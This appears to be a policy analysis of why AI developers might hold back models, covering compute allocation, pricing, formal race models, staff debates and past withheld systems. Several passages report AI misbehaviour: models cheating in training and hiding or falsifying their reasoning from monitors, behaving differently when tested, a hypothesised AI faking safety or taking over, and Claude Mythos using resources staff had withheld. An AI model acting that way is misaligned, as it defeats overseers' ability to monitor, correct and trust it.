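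Selling also brings information. Customers try things that a firm's own staff would not think of, and engineers learn what to fix from the failures. In Gan's model, half of what a developer normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. Gan assumed this figure rather than measuring it, but whatever the true fraction, a firm that released nothing would lose some of this learning. It would also lose the chance to win customers while its system was the best available, although that chance is worth less because customers can switch easily.

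### How price competition changes the choice

Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reports that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% to win customers. Prices across AI models fell by 41% while use grew by 50%. If both figures cover the same market and period, total spending fell by about 11.5% (0.59 × 1.5 = 0.885).

Price cuts are especially unattractive to a firm that is short of chips. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI models is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by a little over 10%. Revenue barely changes, but the firm needs about 10% more compute to earn it.

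Competition could keep a firm out of the market. Suppose two developers have equally good AGIs, and preparing one for sale costs $100 million. A developer that sells alone makes $2 billion. If both sell, they undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of running the system, and each loses its $100 million. Once one is selling, the other does better to use its system only in-house. Both would stay out only if they had some understanding, which either could break to make the $2 billion. This extreme case is unlikely in practice, because rival models are never quite identical and more than one developer can make money. But it shows why competition is more likely to keep some AGIs off the market than all of them.

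For a firm that already sells an older model, the effect depends on which of its products the competition hurts. M is a difference between two sums, and a price war can reduce either:

| Case ($ billion a month) | Profit from selling the new system | Profit from the older model if the firm waits | Value of research if the firm waits | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use for the new system in research | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
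| Freed chips do research | 10 | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| The same, and a price war halves profit on both models | 5 | 3 | 6 | −4 |
| The same as the second row, but rivals match only the older model | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

In the last row, the older model no longer earns anything, so the firm moves all its chips to research, where the second half of the chips adds less than the first. A general price war makes internal use more attractive, because rivals' price cuts don't reduce what a firm gains from its own research. But if rivals catch up only with the older model, the firm has to release the new one to have anything worth selling. The second case is closer to what happened in 2026, when developers kept cutting prices and releasing better models.

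### What Anthropic's accounts show

Gan's baseline scenario assumes that 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. As a rough check, Anthropic's accounts indicate that compute for paying customers made up at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026.

Besides capability research, the 73% includes free use of Claude, Anthropic's own internal use and some safety work. It measures dollars, which don't always buy the same amount of computing. It doesn't show that Anthropic was withholding a finished model, because a company can spend heavily on developing its next model while selling its current one. A company's share can also fall. According to estimates that Gan collects, OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025.

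Still, the figure is informative because customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the same half-year. If the 27% applies to the $8.945 billion, Anthropic spent at most $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers and took in at least $6.70 for each of those dollars. That it still put most of its compute to other uses suggests that a developer will give up substantial current revenue to build a better model. It doesn't prove that Anthropic valued each dollar of research compute at $6.70, because the next customer would probably have paid less than the average one.

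A developer is unlikely to stop serving customers entirely, because adding compute to research has diminishing returns. In Gan's model, halving the compute for capability research slows it to about 71% of its former pace. Getting from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts then takes 22.1 months instead of the baseline 18. The delay isn't longer partly because the firm's total stock of chips keeps growing. If the freed chips all went to customers, their share of compute would rise from 45% to 70%, so the firm could serve 56% more demand. How much the four-month delay matters depends on how close the firm's rivals are.

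Gan asks who should give up chips if society wants more safety research. In one calculation, safety's share of compute rises from 5% to 14.8%, with the increase taken entirely from customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Using more of that compute early lowers it to 51%. The 75% is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results illustrate the trade-off and aren't forecasts. Gan finds that once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, society loses less by taking the extra chips from it than from customers. On the 2026 accounts, the chips should probably come from capability research, although free users might account for enough of the 73% to change that conclusion.

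When a firm uses chips for research instead of serving customers, customers have less to buy, whether the research is on safety or on capabilities. The firm is showing restraint only if the chips go to safety research.

### The staff debate of November 2026

Of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly kept for use inside companies or governments. Twenty gave a clear answer about what developers would do with models that can speed up AI research. Ten expected the models to stay internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company. The sample is small, and Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get it, so the interviewees' reasons are more informative than the counts.

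The expected gap between internal and public models has opened. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used data from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to compare the models Anthropic's staff could use with those the public could. The internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model led its best released one by 6.9 points. One month's figure doesn't establish a trend, but the gap was clearly not closing.

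That month Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Researchers described models that cheat to score better in training and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or write a false version of it. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

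Staff were debating several responses. The companies could stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. They could offer outsiders narrower products for business, science or mathematics, without open-ended access to the underlying model. Or they could stop training new models. Some insiders thought the technical problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

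A profit-seeking firm might choose the first option, keeping the model for its own use, even without safety concerns. Narrower products also make commercial sense, since they bring in revenue and give rivals less to copy. Only ending training would clearly hurt both sales and research. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. That could mean rushing a release, but it could also mean announcing that the best model is too dangerous to sell and then using it to build the next one.

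Anthropic's spokesperson denied that keeping a model internal makes it safe. "Our responsibility starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves", the spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's point is right and counts against the first option, because a model that can deceive its monitors can also do so in the company's own data centre.

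The story relies on anonymous sources, and two dozen people are too few to show what most of the staff at two large companies believe. But it is good evidence that the internal-only option was under serious discussion. No one had such evidence when Field and colleagues did their interviews.

### Whether keeping a system from the public is safer

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on an AI Futures Project blog, argues that well-meant delays may make things worse. It recommends that developers delay public release only if they also slow down their research and internal use.

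The argument is that a safety check just before public release would come at the wrong stage. A developer first uses an AI internally to automate its research, and that AI helps build a stronger one. The stronger AI may be capable of taking over, on its own behalf or for a few people who control it. Even if the takeover happened only after release, it would be too late to prevent by then, because the earlier AI would already have shaped the stronger one's goals. The stronger AI might also pass the check by pretending to be safe, or help persuade people to release it.

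Secrecy has drawbacks too. It leaves the most capable AI in the hands of one company and perhaps a few officials, which concentrates power. Voters and legislators see only weaker models, so they don't know what they need to respond to. Outside researchers can't study the strongest systems or use them for safety work. According to the essay, access for selected partners is a poor substitute because it gives society little sense of what the system can do.

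The strongest reply concerns misuse. If one user in ten million wants to build a biological weapon, a release to 100 million people reaches ten of them. An internal system has only a few thousand users, whom the company has hired and can monitor. According to the essay, delay probably reduces this danger in the near term, once models are capable enough to pose it, but the effect over one to five years is less clear. Releasing models in steps lets defenders prepare, while a long delay followed by a release could confront them with a sudden jump in capability. The balance also differs between threats. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse to help with them without hindering many defenders.

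Perhaps the biggest drawback of release, according to the essay, is that it would speed up AI research elsewhere. Rivals would use the system or distil it, which would shorten the time available for safety work and reduce the leader's lead. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, but describes the essay's conclusions as tentative. The guess depends a lot on whether the leader would use its lead for safety work, which would benefit everyone, or to build a stronger system in private, which is what the author warns about.

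Patel argues more simply that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build its own successor. If a company's monitors can't catch the model helping a stranger make a weapon, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging the company's research. This argument is persuasive for a model that might deceive its owner, but less so for one that does whatever it is told. An obedient model could be fairly safe among vetted staff and very dangerous among strangers, so delaying its release to add safeguards against misuse would make sense even if internal use continued. But delay does little about a system with dangerous goals of its own unless the developer also slows its internal use.

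Some proposals would tie a firm's own use of a model to its public release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that makes developers wait before they use a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the wait would be 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Patel would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Brinton would let developers use only publicly released models for internal research.

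Under Patel's or Brinton's rule, a firm could no longer gain by keeping its best system to itself. If research on the freed chips is worth only $1 billion a month with the older model, instead of $6 billion with the new one, M rises from minus $2 billion to $3 billion, and the firm again has a reason to release. It might then release too early. Patel would still give developers time to build safeguards, but every week spent on them would also delay the firm's research, and the firm would decide when they were good enough. If one developer adopted such a rule alone, its rivals could catch up by continuing to use their unreleased models.

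## How competition between developers affects the decision to wait

The rivalry loss R, fixed at $2 billion in the month-of-delay test, depends in practice on what rivals do, and they are making the same calculation about the firm. Each may hurry because the others are hurrying, even if all would rather wait. In most formal models of this race, competition makes firms less careful. A few models show the opposite, mainly because they make different assumptions about who suffers when a system fails and how much a firm can learn by letting a rival go first.

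### More teams, and more knowledge of each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals and ranges from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

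Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every possible precaution. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 3, each team takes 60% of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 40%. With two teams and the same enmity and μ, the chance of disaster is zero.

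Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. For μ = 3 and full enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% |

A team that knows its capability is low cuts its precautions to compensate. If every team's capability is public, the leading team cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close, and can take full precautions only when it is well ahead.

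Extra teams can also reduce the danger, but only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Having more teams then makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

AI developers in 2026 are somewhere between the last two rows of the table. They publish test scores for the systems they sell and usually reveal less about the ones they keep in-house. The model shows how little it takes to produce a dangerous race, but its teams choose their precautions only once, so it can't show how much a developer would lose by waiting a month.

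### What a month costs a racing firm

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies that cost. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. *N* equal firms each decide how much of their compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any firm destroys them all, and arriving early improves a firm's chance of winning a commercial prize. The firms are choosing how fast to develop AGI rather than when to sell it, but a firm considering whether to pause its own use of a system faces much the same trade-off.

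Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay, at every firm, would cut the total hazard of the period. The condition for waiting takes three steps:

1. If one firm waits alone, it cuts the total hazard by only V ÷ N, because it is the source of only one Nth of the danger.
2. Waiting costs the firm *r*, the monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive a month later.
3. Waiting also worsens its odds of winning the prize. Each month of head start improves a firm's odds against each rival by roughly *k*. When the firms are level, each has a 1/N chance, and a month's delay lowers it by k(N − 1) ÷ N². If the prize makes up a share *p* of the industry's total value, the firm loses k(N − 1)p ÷ N of everything it expects to earn.

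So the firm accepts the month if V ÷ N is at least r + k(N − 1)p ÷ N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

Gan assumes three firms, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, k = 0.075 and p = 0.5. Under these assumptions, waiting a month reduces each firm's expected value by 2.75%, with 0.25% from discounting and 2.5% from rivalry. Each firm counts only a third of the hazard, so it waits only if a month's delay would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

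If a common rule makes all the firms wait together, no firm's odds of winning the race change, and the industry takes the whole hazard into account. A one-month delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25%. For a firm racing the others, the cut would have to be 33 times as large.

The consequences in Gan's scenario are large:

| Case | Hazard cut needed to justify a month | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
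|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three firms, prize unaffected by speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two firms racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three firms racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four firms racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The prize is only part of the explanation. If the three firms still competed for it but each took into account all the danger from its own research, they would use 3.1% of their compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. A firm that ignores two-thirds of the danger in effect triples the weight it gives to every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

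Almost no government or industry would accept a pace of 0.06%. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, its best version would extend the period to 30 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

### How far to trust these numbers

This model, like Gan's model of how developers divide their compute, takes its scenario figures of 18 months and 75% from the AI Futures Project. Gan then assumed that racing firms put half their compute into capability research, and chose the value of k that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to drive firms through the period in 18 months, but doesn't predict that it will.

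The fitted k is plausible. It gives a firm a year ahead of two level rivals a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. But OpenAI's flat sales after GPT-6.2 suggest that customers will leave an early leader quickly, and so that k is lower. With k at half its fitted value, the racing period lasts 29.4 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%.

A lower starting danger also narrows the gap. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a firm waits only if waiting cuts the hazard by at least 1.7% a month, about seven times the cut the common rule requires. When the starting danger is below about 12%, no value of k reproduces the assumed speed.

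The case for waiting also depends, like q in the month-of-delay test, on safety research making delay useful. If researchers learned nothing during the extra months, racing firms would not wait, and a common rule would not require them to.

The common rule in this model is the best one for the firms, but it may not be best for everyone else because it leaves out customers' benefits and harm to outsiders. As a rough check, waiting 51 extra months would cost about $56 trillion, based on the $13.1 trillion a year estimated earlier. That delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost more than about $81 trillion, which is less than one year's world output. In the 25% case, the delay is about 30 months and the chance falls by only 21 points, so a catastrophe would have to cost more than about $160 trillion. Long delays are therefore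 easy to justify if the danger is as high as in Gan's main scenario, but harder if it is modest.

### When only one firm slows down

If one of the three firms adopts the common-rule pace by itself, its rivals in Gan's model respond by cutting their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. By Gan's formulas, the careful firm would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%.

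Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has argued that restraint by one developer "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the others kept going. That is too strong in this model, where one developer's restraint lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points. But that developer would give up almost its whole chance of the prize, so it is easy to see why it would refuse.

Spending more on safety reduces risk more than one might expect in a race, but firms offset some of the benefit by going faster. If every firm raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, firms would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, whereas the same safety spending under a common rule would lower it to 4.1%. Firms speed up because a safer system makes speed less frightening, and for the same reason Gan expects no slowdown from the White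 House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

Gan also finds that open publication would slow firms to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. If every firm immediately publishes each discovery it makes about AI capabilities, no firm can get ahead, so none has a reason to race for the prize. A firm that does more research also brings forward the date when every firm reaches AGI. Like the others, it is exposed to all of the resulting danger, so it weighs danger against delay the same way the whole industry would.

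Releasing a finished model's weights is very different, because the developer has already had months to use the model and needn't publish the research behind it. Gan notes that delays and private research would both revive the contest between developers, and that foreign rivals could read anything American firms published. The danger in Gan's theoretical model is loss of control over AI, so it also leaves out criminals who would use the published discoveries.

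### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race rather than drop out, even though the danger gives achieving AGI a negative expected value for them.

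Dziuda says firms take part in the AI race "because other firms are racing," according to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the same account, Bueno de Mesquita says this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds every company would free each of them from the pressure to cut corners.

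The critical size also matters for chip policy. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward. They also make it more dangerous in a crowded market, but can make it safer when there are few competitors, because firms put part of the extra resources into safety. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe if only two or three developers were left.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the argument further, with two players and a prize that goes entirely to whoever deploys first. Invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose an AGI has a 40% chance of working safely. If it does, the firm that deploys first gains $1 trillion. If it doesn't, each firm loses $1 trillion, and launching costs $50 billion. In billions of dollars, the two outcomes are worth

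deploying first: 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 1,000 − 50 = −250

letting the rival deploy: −0.6 × 1,000 = −600

A firm may expect to lose money by deploying AGI and still prefer that to letting a rival deploy it. The expected loss from disaster, $600 billion, is the same whichever firm deploys, so it cancels out of the comparison. The firm therefore deploys for any prize above $125 billion, the point at which its expected gain covers the launch cost. If no rival would deploy, the prize would have to reach $1.625 trillion for the launch to be worthwhile. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region". If the cost of disaster doubles, the upper figure rises to $3.125 trillion but the lower one stays at $125 billion, so the greater danger does not make the firm less likely to deploy.

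A firm hurries more when it worries that its rival is careless. If it thinks its own system has a 45% chance of working safely and its rival's has 40%, deploying first reduces the damage it expects to suffer by $50 billion, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In this example the premium covers the whole launch cost, so the firm would deploy however small the prize. Each firm can believe that the other's system is less likely to work safely.

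The cancellation in Tan's result depends on the strong assumption that if the firm doesn't deploy, its rival will, with the same danger. With the original numbers, waiting is better if there is more than a 58% chance that nobody deploys when the firm holds back. If the loss from a disaster doubles, that threshold falls to 29%. So a greater danger does deter a firm that sees some chance its rival will also hold back.

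Tan's argument also fits firms less well than governments, its main focus, because the leading AI firm doesn't take the whole market. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI earned about 37% of the two firms' combined revenue with Anthropic, though they count their sales differently. If the follower could expect 37% of the prize, the firm in the example would deploy first only for a prize above about $480 billion. With an equal split, it would have no reason to go first. For this reason, Tan suggests agreements to share the prize, along with liability large enough to make the deploying firm's loss bigger than its rival's.

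### Whether a rival would notice a pause

A firm's decision to wait can depend on whether it expects its rival to wait too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each advance their technology until they stop for good. Only advancing creates danger, so firms that have stopped can keep earning from what they have built. If another step would raise profits by 5% and carry a 3% risk of disaster, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 6%, it prefers to stop only if its rival also stops.

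When two competing firms can each see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends before a disaster. A firm that stops when the risk outweighs the gain knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone. If this information is delayed, a firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival finds out, so both may keep going until a disaster happens.

If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, both will keep racing until disaster, even though either would stop under the right conditions. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops is tempted to keep racing until then.

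Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find the reverse, but they consider different kinds of information. A firm has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, and loses that reason if it learns the rival has stopped. Developers can currently learn a fair amount about how close their rivals are from public test scores. They know very little about whether rivals have stopped, because outsiders cannot easily see whether a firm has paused its internal research. The gap between firms' internal and public models adds to the problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later model by Fudenberg and Koh, firms are more tempted to break away from cooperation when rivals take longer to see their progress.

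### When competition makes firms more careful

In ordinary markets, firms compete partly on safety. An airline with a bad crash record loses passengers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this idea to companies that build products on someone else's model, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Spending more on safety training reduces these losses, so the agency can undercut its rivals and take some of their customers.

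Part of what a firm gains from safety in Tsoy's model is business taken from rivals, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With three firms selling fairly similar products, Tsoy's formulas put each firm's target for safety training about 29% above the level the three would choose together. Firms in Gan's model instead move too fast, because there speed wins business from rivals.

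The company that supplies the underlying model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it must negotiate fees with each one and recovers only part of that benefit, so it may invest too little. Intense competition among the agencies can also lower total safety spending, because agencies with thin profits gain less from avoiding accidents.

An AGI developer is in the supplier's position, so Tsoy's favorable result applies mainly to its customers. The model also leaves out catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should push AI developers to prevent many kinds of accident, because customers notice an unreliable product and safety is hard to separate from quality. But competition gives developers little reason to study rare disasters that no customer has experienced.

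Competition can also make firms hold a system back for selfish reasons. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can deploy now or spend a period testing. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. The first to deploy gets a larger market share but pays for part of any harm. Because the two systems are similar, each firm learns something about its own system from what happens to its rival's.

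If private testing works well, a firm learns nothing extra from deploying early, so its only reason to do so is to get ahead of its rival. Both firms may then rush out systems they should have tested first, each only because it expects the other to deploy. If private testing works badly and the systems are very similar, each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk of deploying first and showing whether the systems are safe. Both then wait longer than would be best even for the two of them together. Choi and colleagues find that, as the chance of an unsafe system rises, the market can move from a rush to this standoff, and then to a point where nobody would deploy under any arrangement.

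The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes testing less reliable. That could make each firm more likely to wait for a rival to deploy first, but only if it can learn from the rival's mistakes and survive them. It could do both if a rival's chatbot gave bad advice, but perhaps neither if a rival's AGI escaped its developer's control, in which case no firm would gain by deploying second.

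### How people and firms have behaved

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

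The experiment supported neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. A further analysis found that players reacted to each other instead. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe nearly doubled after an opponent did. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

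Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the planned tests failed, so the patterns need confirming. The players were also risking their own winnings, not a shared catastrophe, and had no board or safety team. Still, it is a little worrying that raising the danger from 60% to 90% had no visible effect, whereas firms in Gan's model do respond to danger.

There is less evidence from real developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories usually come from insiders and seldom show whether a longer test would have found anything. Still, they fit the models, since testing is one of the few kinds of safety work that a firm can cut in the week before a launch.

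Firms also watch each other's products. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources away from planned products to respond. A rival's success can therefore change a developer's plans within days, though this episode doesn't show that OpenAI cut safety work. Launches that fall close together are weaker evidence that firms are reacting to each other, because firms that release a new model every few months will often coincide by chance. For example, reviews of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 both appeared in November 2026.

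Some developers have been cautious despite competition. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those companies still released the models, but they spent money on caution while competing. OpenAI went further in 2026 by slowing its release of Astra. Gan's formula can explain that decision, since it implies that a firm waits if it thinks a month's delay will remove enough danger. A theory in which competition always outweighs caution can't explain it.

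*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, and competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity. The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, at 16.6% if governments and companies took no new measures. With practical countermeasures, they put it below 10%, so they evidently thought policy could reduce the pressure to race. These figures are opinions, and the $100 billion threshold is low compared with the disasters in the race models.

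### Cheap open-weight rivals

Developers also face competition from cheaper models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Its examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want to restrict these models and build up American ones, so they had a reason to emphasise how widely the Chinese models were used, but the companies they named are large and could afford any model.

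Cheap copies have a mixed effect on the decision to wait. They lower the price that even the winner can charge, and a smaller prize is less worth racing for. In Gan's scenario, cutting the prize's share of industry value from 50% to 25% reduces capability research from 50% of compute to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But copies also shorten a firm's lead. In the earlier comparison of fading advantages, a firm whose advantage halves every six months loses about 12% of its expected profit by waiting one month, compared with 2.75% in Gan's model.

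Open models also reduce what a firm can achieve by waiting. The best of them are some months behind the leading closed models. If a developer withholds a system because criminals might misuse it, and an open model with the same abilities appears six months later, the developer has delayed the risk by six months. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the software that criminals would have attacked, but the benefit of withholding the system for longer shrinks quickly.

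Competition from less capable open models doesn't force a developer to release its most powerful system, since a weaker one that stays just ahead of them may be enough to keep its customers. Pressure from Chinese models therefore helps explain price cuts and frequent releases more than it helps predict when a firm would release an AGI.

### Reputation, careful customers and unequal firms

In most of these models, the only thing a reckless firm has to fear is the catastrophe itself. Real firms can lose customers, staff and political support after much smaller accidents, and many businesses will pay more for a system they trust. A small addition to Gan's formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose each extra month of safety work raises the value of the firm by *g*, because customers will pay more for a safer product. The firm then waits if

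V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p − Ng

With g at 1% a month, the hazard cut a racing firm requires falls from 8.3% to about 5.3%. With g at about 2.7% a month, it falls to 0.25%, the level of the common rule. Competition would be harmless only if customers valued safety highly and could recognise it. A hospital can tell whether a system makes mistakes with prescriptions, but not whether the developer's next model will be controllable.

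Gan, Tan, and Choi and colleagues all start with equal firms, but real developers differ in money, chips and technical lead. A big lead might let a firm be more careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is far enough ahead takes every precaution, because the second team gains nothing by taking risks. In Gan's model, a lead helps much less. A firm a year ahead of two level rivals still loses about 2.1% of its expected value by waiting a month, because its odds of winning fall, compared with 2.5% when all three are level.

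The two models differ because in Armstrong and colleagues' model the top team wins everything, however narrow its lead, while in Gan's each extra month of lead slightly improves the odds of winning. AI in 2026 looks more like Gan's model, since customers move gradually between developers and no single launch has settled the market. If so, a leader can't count on ever being far enough ahead that waiting won't reduce its odds. But a leader with plenty of cash and a strong older model to sell can bear the 2.1%, while a firm that needs its next launch to pay for its chips may not be able to.

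## AI systems that firms have held back, and for how long

In about ten publicly known cases, firms have held back AI systems for safety, ethical or reputational reasons, although a racing developer in Gan's main scenario would rarely choose to wait. The sample is small and skewed, but it gives some idea of how long restraint lasts and what ends it.

### From face search to Voice Engine

The oldest case dates from 2011, when Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built technology for identifying people from photographs of their faces but had decided not to offer it because people could use it very badly. Facebook later built an app that let employees identify colleagues by pointing a phone at them, and kept it in-house. A start-up called Clearview AI then collected billions of photographs from the web and sold face search to police forces, as *The New York Times*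 revealed in January 2020. Neither Google nor Facebook responded by releasing a rival service, but their restraint did not prevent police from getting the technology.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, in stages during 2019 because it feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce misinformation. It released a weak version in February and the full one in November. According to *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, an April 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, that fear turned out to be overblown. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two graduate students had already published their own copy of the model. The delay cost OpenAI little, since it had no product to sell at the time, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity.

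Google had far more at stake with LaMDA, a chatbot it demonstrated in May 2021 but did not open to the public. Its executives worried that a chatbot that made things up could damage the company's reputation. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have hurt Google's advertising business, which depends on people clicking through search results. Google opened Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022.

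Anthropic also had a working assistant before ChatGPT came out. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, partly because the company did not want to speed up progress in AI. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company gave access to a handful of partners and delayed a general release because of the risk of impersonation, especially in an election year. Other companies were already selling voice cloning. A year later, OpenAI still had not released Voice Engine widely.

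### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed.

About 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software got access to the model. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple, worked directly with Anthropic in a programme called Project Glasswing, and Anthropic gave away $100 million in usage credits. The aim was to fix as many software flaws as possible before the public, and therefore criminals, could use models this capable.

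Anthropic also worried that Mythos might do harm without a criminal directing it. Understanding AI reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use in which the model took reckless steps to finish difficult tasks, sometimes using resources that staff had deliberately kept from it. Anthropic said that the worst incidents involved earlier versions and that Mythos was less reckless than previous models. It still urged its partners not to use the model where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

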